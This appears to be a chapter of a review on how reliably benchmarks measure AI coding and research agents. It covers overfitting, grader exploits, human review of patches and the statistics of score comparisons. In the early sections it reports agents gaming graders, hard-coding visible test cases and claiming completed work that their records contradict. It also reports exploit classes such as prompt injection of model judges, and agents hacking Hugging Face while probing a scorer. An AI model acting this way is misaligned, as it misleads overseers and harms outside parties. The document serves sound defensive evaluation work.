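### High marks on two examples

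*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which good visible scores were almost meaningless. Its 25 tasks require a coding agent to build or improve another agent, such as one that translates scientific papers or answers questions about a database. In the ten tasks that start from scratch, the coding agent receives a written requirement and two example cases. Six hidden cases then test the finished agent, including on parts of the requirement that the examples don't cover.

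Five models attempted these ten tasks once each. Eleven of the 50 runs ended development with at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, but their products averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. The average for all 50 runs was 11.2, so the runs that looked nearly perfect did no better than the rest. The eleven runs may have had a different mix of tasks, but scores on the examples seem to have been no use for deciding which products were ready.

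Overfitting is only part of the explanation. Of the 270 hidden test runs that the researchers traced, 58% failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the program crashed or timed out. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are also weaker than the leaders on OWE-Bench.

The five tasks that start with a working agent give cleaner evidence, because their visible and hidden cases come from the same pool. The benchmark keeps the version with the highest visible score. These versions gained 13.1 points over the starting agent on visible cases and 1.8 on hidden ones. Some of the difference must be luck, given how the versions were chosen, but the researchers also found code written for particular visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote code that matched keywords in each request to instructions for the visible categories. Its agent gained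 59.4 points on visible cases and lost 15.1 on hidden ones.

More examples didn't reliably help. On two tasks, going from no examples to two raised hidden scores by about 30 points. With four examples, one score stayed about the same and the other fell from 33.5 to 15.2. Each condition had only three runs, so the fall may not be a general pattern.

Users can't rely on the agents' own reports either. Wang, Qian and colleagues compared 42 final reports on newly built agents with the records of the work. In six of the reports, the agent said it had completed something, but the records contradicted this.

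### How easy benchmarks are to hack

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for ways to score on existing benchmarks without solving any tasks. Its system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to work out how a benchmark computes its score, look for weaknesses and build a working exploit. The exploit has to go through the official evaluation and can use only information and actions available to a model during a real test.

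BenchJack produced a working exploit for all ten benchmarks the team examined, and nearly perfect scores on nine. They included SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. It found 219 flaws, which the team sorts into eight classes:

| Class of flaw | What it means |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
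| Remote code execution | The grader runs material that the agent controls |
| Prompt injection | Text in the agent's work can influence a model judge |
| Weak string matching | The grader rewards superficial matches in the text |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The grader checks something easier than the task |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent could have altered |
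| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than its work requires |

The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor guide to how unreliable its scores are. Most flaws affected either one task or every task, and a single flaw that affects every task can make all the scores unreliable. Isolation failures and trust in untrusted output were the most damaging, and one or both made six of the ten benchmarks exploitable.

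These results show what agents could do, not what they have done. For example, every agent could have used SWE-bench's version-history leak, but very few recent solutions did. Some models rely on such leaks much more. Wang, Li and colleagues report that IQuest-Coder-V1 got about a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers by copying fixes from the history.

After one round of patches to the benchmarks, almost none of the original exploits worked, but BenchJack usually found new ones. The team then repeated the process on four benchmarks with better separation between agent and grader. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of the tasks were still hackable, and on two of the benchmarks BenchJack couldn't hack any. A different attacker might still succeed. The team concludes that where the agent and grader run in the same process, patches aren't enough and the designers have to rebuild the evaluation.

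### How often agents try

AI reviewers read the records of all 2,912 runs in OWE-Bench and found attempted exploits in 38 (1.3%), and people checked each attempt that counted. The count includes failed and abandoned attempts, but only if the agent's commands show that it was pursuing the score without doing the intended work. The total depends somewhat on that definition. Ten of the 38 runs reused public example shapes in a reconstruction task, which Cole and colleagues consider the least clear-cut kind of attempt. They left out another eleven borderline cases.

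Two of the weakest models, Inkling and Beam 1.0, had high rates of attempts to game the grader, but Argon had the highest, at 5.3%. Seven of Argon's eleven attempts were on MicroPython. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. Eight other exploits earned some reward, but they added at most 0.13 points to any model's average.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 audit every TasteVal submission, and they checked each one it flagged. The auditor flagged none of the official submissions from four recent models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Training on the validation set was the most common violation, accounting for a third of all invalid submissions in the study.

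TasteVal found no violations in about 180 runs across the four models. That is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%, so its result doesn't clearly differ from OWE-Bench's. TasteVal's monitor can also block forbidden experiments before they run. Without that monitor, Claude Opus 4.8's scored submission broke the rules in one of 48 runs.

### Safeguards

The most important protection is to grade the work somewhere the agent can't reach. OWE-Bench copies only the agreed files into a separate offline environment and tests them with clean copies of the source and checking code, so changes to the agent's copies have no effect. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng et al.) also rebuilds each program from its source code, then runs it without permission to read the expected answers or write to the score file. *Frontier-Eng* makes its graders read-only and takes scores from the grader's output. This protects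 the grader, but an agent can still overfit to the grader's feedback.

Isolation should also limit what the agent can reach outside the benchmark. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to understand a benchmark's scorer.

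Testing a grader for exploits before release, as in OWE-Bench, can expose weaknesses that isolation doesn't fix. Zeng and colleagues found several successful attacks on early versions of their graders. One attack made a cryptographic function appear 194 times faster, while the reference solution made it only 38 times faster. They now vary the inputs during timing to prevent this attack. Designers should repeat these tests when they change the grader or when much stronger models appear.

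Reviewing the records of real runs can catch exploits that the trials missed. People can check the runs that the AI reviewer flags to remove false alarms, but this can't find hacks that the reviewer missed. They could also read a random sample of the runs it cleared to get some idea of how much it misses.

Designers need a rule for scoring runs in which they confirm cheating. OWE-Bench gives a run zero if a deliberate exploit reached the graded work. TasteVal discards the offending submission and scores the run by its best valid one, or by the weak starting solution if none remains. If a run produced a valid result of 0.8 and then a hacked result of 1.5, OWE-Bench's rule would give it 0 and TasteVal's would give it 0.8.

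TasteVal's rule better measures the research a model can do, but it doesn't lower the model's score for an unsuccessful attempt to cheat. Benchmarks that use this rule should report the number of attempts to cheat alongside the score. Designers should also choose their rule before they see which models it affects. Cole and colleagues published the original scores of the eight runs they set to zero, so readers can recalculate the results under a different rule.

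## Realistic tasks against measurable ones

An agent can earn its score honestly, on well-hidden cases and without any leaked solution, and still be less useful at work than the score suggests. One reason is that the task may differ from real work. A task can be realistic in some ways and not in others:

- *Subject.* People really need the work done, as with a bug that users have reported.
- *Working conditions.* The agent faces what a person doing the job would face, such as unclear goals, slow feedback and other people.
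- *Standard of acceptance.* The work succeeds if the client or the project's maintainers would accept it.

SWE-bench uses real bugs, but the agent can't ask the person who reported a bug what they meant, and a patch counts as good enough if it passes the tests. TasteVal's tasks resemble research at an AI company, but the agent gets a reliable score after each successful experiment, which researchers often don't get.

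Even benchmarks built to measure economic value tend not to reproduce real working conditions well. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three of them for Epoch AI, including GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects. They expect agents to become more useful in practice as scores rise. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so they don't think high scores would mean that agents could take over whole professions.

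### Counting messiness

METR's researchers use *messiness* to mean the features of real work that clean tasks lack, and their rubric scores a task on 16 of them. Jaffe and Sherburn gave their own TasteVal tasks an average of 7.5, about double the average of roughly 3.7 for the tasks METR used for its first time-horizon estimates. The average TasteVal task still lacks more than half of the features.

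The count gives every feature the same weight, though some matter much more than others. TasteVal's agents always have a clear measure of progress and never have to coordinate with anyone in real time. Jaffe and Sherburn consider the features their tasks lack to be among the most important in frontier research. They also rated the realism of the tasks themselves, which may have made the benchmark look more realistic than it is.

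The rubric seems more useful as a checklist than as a scale. Designers can use it to find which features a task lacks, then add one and measure how much the scores change.

### Why measurable tasks might inflate scores

Many researchers suspect that agents look better on benchmarks than they are, because benchmarks favour work that is easy to score. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

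1. Designers choose tasks that a program can score.
2. Such tasks give agents clean feedback while they work.
3. Agents do better with clean feedback.
4. Therefore, benchmark scores overstate how well agents do ordinary work.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggests that models may become especially good at tasks whose results a program can check, because developers often train them by rewarding such results. METR thought this could help explain why two of its own findings seemed to conflict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of the tasks that take people an hour, yet experienced open-source developers in a METR trial worked more slowly when they used AI, even though many of their tasks were also about an hour long.

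Scores could also be too high because a program checks only part of what a client or maintainer wants. That would be true even if agents got no feedback, so this explanation needs separate evidence.

### Which tasks designers choose

There is good evidence that designers choose tasks they can score. SWE-bench kept only pull requests that came with tests, and TasteVal was designed so that scoring would be quick and vary little by chance.

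Human grading doesn't remove this selection. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) started from the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork. It excluded physical work, projects that require interaction with people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. That left 43 categories, and the final benchmark covers 23.

But choosing work that is easy to grade may also disadvantage agents. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded back-end software development, because graders couldn't easily evaluate it on their web-based platform. Agents are better at programming than at most freelance work, so this exclusion probably lowered their scores.

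### Easy scoring doesn't require feedback

A task that is easy to score does not necessarily give the agent clean feedback. A grader can score the work automatically without showing the agent anything, as SWE-bench does with its tests and OWE-Bench does with its aircraft simulator. Agents get scores from the benchmark as they work only if its designers provide them, as in TasteVal and Frontier-Eng.

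Tasks with hidden tests may still be cleaner than ordinary work because their goals are clearer, even though the agent gets no feedback from those tests. METR points out that an issue may be more clearly scoped if developers could write many explicit tests for it. An agent can then write similar tests of its own.

### What happens when the metric is hidden

Researchers can test how much agents depend on clean feedback by removing it and leaving the rest of the task unchanged. Jaffe and Sherburn came close to this by creating versions of four TasteVal tasks that hid the scoring rule and the validation data. The agent also got no validation scores and knew only that a score on hidden data existed. The team tried to keep the goal clear enough that success would not depend on a lucky guess.

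Two models attempted each of the four tasks six times. Their compute multipliers, which compare their efficiency with the best expert's, fell by about half:

| Model | Normal tasks | Metric hidden | Share of normal multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% (19% to 104%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% (13% to 110%) |

Both intervals include 100%, so neither drop is statistically significant. Still, the best estimate is that hiding the metric reduces a model's measured efficiency by about half.

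No expert attempted the new versions, so the multipliers compare agents that couldn't see the metric with people who could. If hiding the metric had also doubled the computing time the experts needed, Opus 5.0 would have kept its small lead over them. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore treat the lower figures as a minimum for how the models would compare with experts in the same conditions.

The experiment also took away the precise goal and the feedback at the same time, so some of the drop may have come from agents not knowing what to aim for. Buildrix, the building engineering benchmark, showed that unclear requirements alone can severely lower a score.

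In almost every run, both models tried to replace the missing feedback by making their own test data. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets similar to what it expected the hidden data to be. Opus 4.5 mostly held out part of its training data, and its results on that part often predicted the hidden score poorly. Building a good substitute for a missing metric is an important research skill, and the normal version of TasteVal hardly tests it.

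Agents can score lower when the metric is hidden and still improve at the same rate. The two models lost similar proportions, so there is no sign in this experiment that the multiplier grows more slowly when the metric is hidden. If the loss stayed at about half, agents with a hidden metric would be about three months behind agents that can see it, because TasteVal's recent doubling time is three months. A large drop in score may therefore amount to only a short delay, though two models aren't enough to establish that the loss would stay at half.

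### From passing tests to a mergeable patch

The evidence about acceptance is stronger, at least for software. In 2025, METR graded an AI agent's work in two ways. The agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 18 issues from two open-source projects. These issues had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the developers' hidden tests in 38% of its attempts.

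METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches, looking for five kinds of problem:

- missing or incorrect core functionality
- too few tests for the new code
- missing or inadequate documentation
- errors in formatting or type annotations
- other poor code quality, such as code that is hard to read or maintain

A patch was ready to merge only if it had none of the five problems. Every patch had at least three, so none was ready. The four patches that passed the hidden tests needed an estimated 26 more minutes of work on average, about a third of the average time the original developers had spent on an issue.

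Four patches are too few to show how often passing patches are mergeable. If half of all passing patches were good enough to merge, four rejections in a row would happen about one time in 16. The two projects are also large and mature, with strict rules about documentation and style that many companies don't have. METR's staff, who don't maintain either project, reviewed the patches.

METR's larger study, published in March 2026, fixed several of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They were not told whether a person or a model had written the patches, which came from five models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

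Reviewers don't always agree about what to merge, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. To correct for this, METR divided the models' merge rates by 0.68:

corrected merge rate = share of tasks with a patch the maintainers would merge / 0.68.

Judging by the number of patches reviewed, the five models passed SWE-bench's tests on about 56% of the tasks. The maintainers would have merged patches for about 21% of the tasks, or about 31% after the correction. METR puts the average gap between the test score and the corrected merge rate at 24 points, so about half of the passing patches were still not good enough to merge.

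The correction assumes that reviewers are as likely to turn down a good AI patch as a good human one. The correction could be too small if the maintainers recognised some of the human patches and accepted them for that reason. METR also tried a looser standard, counting any patch the maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

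Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others didn't fix the bug properly or broke something else, which better tests could have caught. The 24-point gap therefore comes partly from weak tests and partly from problems that call for human review, and designers could close some of it by improving the tests alone.

METR also counted every patch that failed the tests as unmergeable. In a small check of 27 issues, the maintainers would have merged a failing patch for only one. OpenAI's audit found far more unfair tests, but a patch rejected by an unfair test may have other faults.

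The agents had no chance to revise their patches, which is the most important difference from real work. Human contributors usually get comments from a maintainer and submit an improved version, so a first patch that isn't mergeable may need only 20 more minutes of work. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the agents could do. Its results show that an agent that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified wouldn't resolve 60% of a project's issues without further help.

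The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. Test scores rose nearly 10 points a year faster than corrected merge rates, so the gap would be wider for current models if the trend continued. But that difference was only weakly significant, and it shrank to about 4 points a year, with a large margin of error, when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

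### How good a standard merging is

A maintainer's approval is a more realistic standard than a set of tests, but maintainers miss things too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Nine produced no significant improvement or made the program slower. Nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached. A benchmark that measured speed directly would have been a more accurate test of these changes than the maintainers' approval.

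Problems can also appear long after a merge, so maintenance is another possible standard. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests from five commercial agents and comparable human contributors for 90 days after merging. No agent's code needed more maintenance per line than the humans' code. Projects reverted changes by OpenAI's Codex half as often as human changes, and changes by Devin 1.3 times as often.

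That is encouraging for anyone who already uses agents, but it doesn't contradict METR's results. People chose which jobs to give the agents and could correct the work before merging it, whereas METR's agents had to attempt every task in the sample alone.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) tested more directly whether better scores lead to more accepted work. It used two kinds of natural experiment: a 19-day period when Claude Fable 5 was unavailable, and five occasions when the coding tool Claude Code switched to a new model. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on benchmarks than the models they replaced. After the upgrades, the rate at which projects merged pull requests within seven days changed by −0.9 points (95% interval −1.9 to 0.2). Access to Fable 5 raised it by a statistically insignificant 1.4 points.

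The interval for the upgrades is narrow enough to rule out a large rise in the merge rate, but developers may still have got more done. A developer with a better model may give it harder jobs, and the merge rate would stay the same while the work improved. Maintainers also have limited time for reviews, however good the patches are. A fixed set of tasks avoids the first problem, which is one advantage benchmarks have over records of real work.

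### Freelance projects and paying clients

The Remote Labor Index applies a realistic standard of acceptance to a much wider range of work. Its 240 projects include jewellery design, architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. Freelancers had already done most of them for clients, and each project includes the brief, the client's files and the freelancer's finished work. The projects took a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, with means of 28.9 hours and $633.

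In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three human graders compare the agent's work on each project with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as meeting the brief at least as well. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that meet this standard. The RLI reports 94.4% agreement between graders.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project, but these often omitted important qualities, so a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. The graders therefore judge the work as a whole and write a justification.

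When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Import AI (2026) put the best rate at 16.1% in July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives slightly different figures for the latest models tested:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |

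These results are from before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the best agents today would probably score higher.

The rise is due to changes in the test setup as well as better models. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. The later ones had $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. They also revised their drafts in response to a second agent, which criticised each one as a demanding client might. Fable 5's higher budget makes its lead over Opus 4.8 harder to interpret, although the Center set it higher because Fable 5 costs more per token.

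The Remote Labor Index differs from programming benchmarks in the kind of work it tests as well as in its standards, so its 16% automation rate does not show that scores on those benchmarks are inflated. Many of its projects require skill with graphical software, and agents are still weak at that. An analysis of early failures found that 36% of failed projects were incomplete and 18% had technical problems such as empty or corrupt files. A simple program could have caught many of those failures, so they have little to do with clients' higher standards.

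A better test is to grade the same work both automatically and by hand, as METR did. The Center built an automated judge that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. It adjusted the judge's threshold so that four earlier models got an average automation rate of about 3%, matching the human graders. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Human graders | Automated judge |
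|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge overestimated both models by a factor of more than two. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did (rank correlation 0.90), so it could be useful for comparing models but not for estimating how much work they can do. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around to notice the difference.

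Scale AI, which developed the benchmark with the Center, sells human-labelled data, so it benefits from the belief that human graders are necessary. But the comparison with the human grades supports that belief for this judge.

The projects also test an assumption behind METR's time horizon, that tasks are harder for agents if they take people longer. In the Remote Labor Index, success rates stay flat or rise slightly as projects get longer. Agents can finish some long programming or illustration jobs in minutes but can't transcribe music reliably, even though a skilled musician does it quickly. A trend measured on software tasks may therefore be a poor guide to other kinds of work.

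### Why scores can also be too low

Several features of benchmarks push scores in the other direction. OWE-Bench's difficulty filter is one, and TasteVal's low spending on agents is another.

Agents may also do better with more careful *elicitation*, meaning finding the prompts, tools and working arrangements that bring out a model's full ability. Jaffe and Sherburn did little of this for TasteVal, and METR used a basic agent in its 2025 comparison. The Center for AI Safety says its critic agent improved results on freelance projects, which suggests that some earlier failures came from agents accepting their own first drafts.

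Removing the messy parts of a job can make it harder as well as easier. At work, an agent could ask what a vague request means and might have access to the company's earlier projects and style guide. A benchmark that keeps the vague request but removes the person who could explain it is less realistic than one that removes both.

Standards for accepting code may change too. METR considers whether documentation and tidy code will matter less if agents do most of the maintenance, since agents read and write code faster than people. It thinks this is somewhat unlikely, because clear code should help anyone who works on a large project.

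These effects don't simply cancel out. METR's gap applies to first-draft patches for three open-source projects, and TasteVal's to four research tasks. Nobody has measured how much more an agent could do on the same tasks with an expert's budget, a reviewer's comments and a colleague to ask. There is good evidence that test pass rates overstate how often a first attempt is ready to use, but much weaker evidence for the broader claim that benchmarks overstate what agents could do in a well-run workplace.

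### Four compromises

Designers can make a benchmark more realistic and still score part of it automatically. One option is a rubric for whether code is ready to merge, such as METR's list of five problems. Programs can check formatting and run the tests, while a reviewer or a model judge assesses documentation and code quality. This works best where professionals agree on what good work includes. For design work, the Remote Labor Index found that such rubrics weren't enough.

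Researchers can sometimes turn a vague quality into something a program can measure. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) measures maintainability by having an agent make a second change to code after either a person or an agent made the first. If the second change succeeds less often when an agent wrote the first, the agent's code was harder to build on. This method measures one practical consequence of poor code and needs no reviewer, but code that an agent can easily build on may still be hard for people to read.

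Hidden operating conditions are another compromise. In OWE-Bench, the goal is clear, but the agent has to work out which conditions its solution must handle and how much testing is enough. Cole and colleagues regard these decisions as much of what makes real engineering difficult. A program can still grade the result, and scores drop 18 points from visible to hidden cases, which shows that this kind of realism has a large effect. Hidden conditions don't reproduce a client who changes their mind or a goal that nobody has properly defined.

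Human grading of a sample can correct the automatic scores for all the other runs. Suppose that a share P of the runs passes the automatic grader, and that people would accept a share a of the passing runs and a share r of the failing ones. The corrected score is

P × a + (1 − P) × r.

If 80% of runs pass, and people accept 60% of the passing runs and 5% of the failing ones, the corrected score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 49%. Reviewing about 100 randomly chosen passing runs is enough to estimate their acceptance rate to within about 10 points, and takes much less work than grading thousands of runs by hand.

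A grader calibrated on older models may overrate newer ones, as the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index did. Designers should therefore update the correction by having people grade a new sample for each important model, especially if its work looks more polished than that of earlier models.

The best way to measure the effect of working conditions is to pair clean and messy versions of the same task, because the subject and the grader stay the same. TasteVal's hidden-metric tasks show the promise of this method and how much data it needs. If the drop for Opus 5.0 had been about as large and as variable on all eight tasks, the interval would have narrowed to roughly 25% to 85% of the normal multiplier, which would have ruled out the possibility of no effect. A third version that gives the agent the scoring rule but not the validation scores would separate the effect of an unclear goal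 from that of missing feedback.

Experts would also need to attempt the messy versions, and they would have to be new ones, because the original experts already know how the grader scores the tasks. At TasteVal's average cost per expert run, two experts for each of the four tasks would cost about $73,000.

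## When a difference between two scores is real

A model that scores a few points more than another may be better at the work, or it may just have been lucky. Luck affects an agent's score in three ways:

- *Task sampling.* The designers could have chosen a different, equally reasonable set of tasks, which might have suited the model better or worse.
- *Run-to-run variation.* The same agent takes different steps each time it attempts a task.
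- *Grader noise.* A grader that times a program or runs a simulation can give the same work slightly different scores.

An agent's score varies much more from run to run on a single task than when averaged over many tasks. On *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark for making programs faster, an agent's reward on one task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points between runs, but its overall score varied by only 0.6 to 3.9. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score from one run per task could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used. An improvement of two or three points in an overall score may therefore still be noise.

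Grader noise mostly averages out as well. On OWE-Bench's concrete-building task, score differences due to grader noise have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, but that task is one of 26 and each model attempts it eight times. A grader that is always too strict is a more serious problem, because its errors don't average out and the usual confidence intervals don't account for them. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Scores rose by up to 12 points after the repairs, although the agents' ranking hardly changed.

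### Why more tasks help more than more runs

Suppose a benchmark has n tasks and an agent attempts each one k times. Let σ_T be the spread of the agent's true average scores across tasks, and σ_R the spread of its runs on a single task. The standard error (SE) of its overall score is then given by

SE² = σ_T² / n + σ_R² / (n × k).

Running the agent more times on each task reduces only the uncertainty from variation between runs. Adding tasks reduces both that and the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. With few tasks, the uncertainty from the choice of tasks stays large however often the agent repeats them.

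On OWE-Bench, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 54.6%, with a 95% interval from 46.2% to 63.0%. The interval extends 8.4 points, or 1.96 standard errors, either way, so the standard error is about 4.3 points. The benchmark has 26 tasks, and multiplying the standard error by √26 gives a standard deviation of about 22 points between the model's average scores on different tasks. Halving the standard error would take four times as many similar tasks, or 104.

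The choice of subjects can change a model's overall score. Fable 5.2 averaged about 60% in software, physical engineering and machine learning, but 37.4% in scientific computing. Without the seven scientific computing tasks, its overall score would have been about 61%.

ExpertCrowd-SWE, with 100 tasks, has the same limitation. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that the intervals for task sampling are two to ten times as wide as those for run-to-run variation. Claude Opus 5.5's score has a margin of error of 4.7 points with five runs per task. Based on the reported spread between runs, the margin would be roughly 5.3 points with one run per task and 4.5 with unlimited runs.

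A fixed number of runs is better spread over more tasks. Running 104 tasks twice takes as many runs as running 26 tasks eight times and gives a much more precise score, but it requires the work of building 78 more good tasks.

Some leaderboards publish intervals that cover only run-to-run variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) criticises Terminal-Bench for this. Such an interval is appropriate if people care only about those particular tasks, as with a list of famous unsolved problems. Most people want to know how an agent would do on other work of the same kind, so they need a wider interval that also covers variation from the choice of tasks.

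Even the wider interval relies on the assumption in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that the questions are a random draw from a much larger, imaginary collection. OWE-Bench's tasks were not drawn at random, so its interval applies at best to tasks that similar experts would write and the same filters would accept. Related tasks also provide less information than independent ones. On two popular question sets, allowing for related questions made some standard errors more than three times as large. Three of OWE-Bench's 26 tasks involve reconstructing machine parts, so its interval may be somewhat too narrow.

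### Comparing models task by task

A difference between two scores can be real even when their intervals overlap. GPT-6 Astra scored 44.2% on OWE-Bench, with an interval from 36.5% to 51.9%, which overlaps with Fable 5.2's interval. But the two models attempted the same tasks. If the benchmark happens to contain unusually hard tasks, both scores fall, and much of that effect cancels out in the difference between them.

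A *paired comparison* makes use of this. It subtracts one model's score from the other's on each task, then calculates the average difference and its interval. In symbols,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the models do well and badly on the same tasks. Treating the scores as unrelated leaves it out and usually makes the interval too wide:

| Comparison | Lead in points | Interval if unrelated | Paired interval |
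|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 over Astra, OWE-Bench | 10.4 | −1.0 to 21.8 | 3.7 to 17.1 |
| Opus 5.5 over Astra, ExpertCrowd-SWE | 3.6 | −3.6 to 10.8 | −1.4 to 9.7 |

The paired interval for Fable 5.2's lead lies entirely above zero. If the two models were equally good on tasks like these, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The interval doesn't account for bias from the difficulty filter, which used Astra but not Fable 5.2.

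The lead is also uneven. Fable 5.2 scored higher on only 16 of the 26 tasks, a split that could easily happen by chance if we ignore the size of each win. It is about 17 to 18 points ahead of Astra in software and machine learning, but only about two points ahead in physical engineering and scientific computing. Someone choosing a model to design aircraft parts would learn little from the overall gap.

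On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and Astra 63.7%, but the paired interval for the difference includes zero. When Vrdoljak and colleagues randomly swapped the two models' labels within tasks 20,000 times, a gap at least this large appeared 20% of the time (p = 0.20). Pairing helps less here because the models' task scores have a correlation of only 0.42, and on 14 tasks they differ by 40 points or more.

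Opus 5.5 could still be nearly ten points better, so this result doesn't show that the models are equally good. If Opus 5.5's lead stayed at 3.6 points, the benchmark would need about 240 tasks for the paired interval to just exclude zero.

Score differences call for even more caution when a leaderboard has many models, because some pairs can look different by chance. OWE-Bench's 14 models form 91 pairs. If all the models were equally good, we would still expect four or five pairs to look different at the usual 95% level. Vrdoljak and colleagues test other models against the top model and adjust those tests for the number of comparisons. The problem is smaller when most of the gaps are large. On *DeltaScience* (2026), a set of 65 scientific tasks, paired intervals show a difference for 45 of the 55 pairs of agents.

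Wang's results suggest prioritizing more runs per question on some benchmarks. Across many large sets of questions, he finds that run-to-run noise usually exceeds task noise in paired comparisons, because the same questions are difficult for similar models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, a typical pair of models must differ by about 8 points to be distinguishable with one run each. Averaging many runs reduces that gap to 2 to 4 points.

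ExpertCrowd-SWE is an exception to that pattern. With five runs per task, run-to-run noise accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the difference between Opus 5.5 and Astra, calculated from the published spreads. The two models have different strengths, and more runs per task can't reduce the variance this causes. Designers can estimate both sources of variance from a pilot before deciding whether to pay for more runs or more tasks.

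### The two-level bootstrap

A *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the results a team already has. A two-level bootstrap draws both tasks and runs. For one model on OWE-Bench, it works like this:

1. Draw 26 tasks at random from the 26, putting each one back after drawing it. Some tasks will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. For each task drawn, draw eight of the model's eight runs in the same way.
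3. Average the runs within each task, then average the tasks, and record the result.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

To compare two models, the team computes both scores from the same drawn tasks and records the difference. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for visual software work, does this 20,000 times, keeping every model's results on a task together. It also repeats the analysis by drawing whole families of related tasks, so that five versions of one problem don't count as five independent pieces of evidence.

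Cole and colleagues found that a two-level bootstrap changed OWE-Bench's intervals by at most 0.3 points compared with the simple formula based on the spread of task averages. Those averages already include some run-to-run noise, and the differences between tasks are much larger, so the simple formula is good enough for this benchmark. A bootstrap is useful when the score has a more complicated definition, such as the best of several attempts.

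### How the time limit changes the leader

The intervals so far apply to one set of test conditions. Cole and colleagues changed one of those conditions by running six models at time limits from 1/128 of the normal limit up to the full limit. The scores of four of them show how the leader changed:

| Share of time limit | Fable 5.2 | Astra | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 2.9% | 8.1% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
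| 1/32 | 9.0% | 14.7% | 4.9% | 14.7% |
| 1/8 | 22.1% | 27.6% | 14.4% | 26.6% |
| 1/4 | 34.1% | 32.3% | 21.4% | 32.1% |
| 1/2 | 43.5% | 38.6% | 31.6% | 37.2% |
| Full | 54.6% | 44.2% | 41.6% | 41.2% |

With one-eighth of the normal time limit or less, Astra scores 5 to 7 points higher than Fable 5.2. The two are about level at a quarter of the limit, and Fable 5.2 leads at half or more. The GPT models work up to the deadline and gain about 5 points each time the limit doubles. The Claude models stop earlier, but each doubling helps them more than the last. It adds only about 2 points when the limit is very short and about 10 points when it is close to the full time. A benchmark that allowed one hour per task could therefore have ranked a different model first without any error in its statistics.

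The stated time limit can affect an agent's score even when the agent never reaches it. On the aircraft task, Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher with an eight-hour limit than with a four-hour limit, and a sixteen-hour limit added another 10.8 points. The records suggest that the first gain came from spending longer on the design. The agent gets twelve practice flights, and Opus 5.5 usually submitted its design soon after the last one. It had typically used all twelve after 51 minutes under the four-hour limit and after 79 minutes under the eight-hour limit. But GLM-5.3 worked for about 1.6 hours and scored the same under the eight- and sixteen-hour limits.

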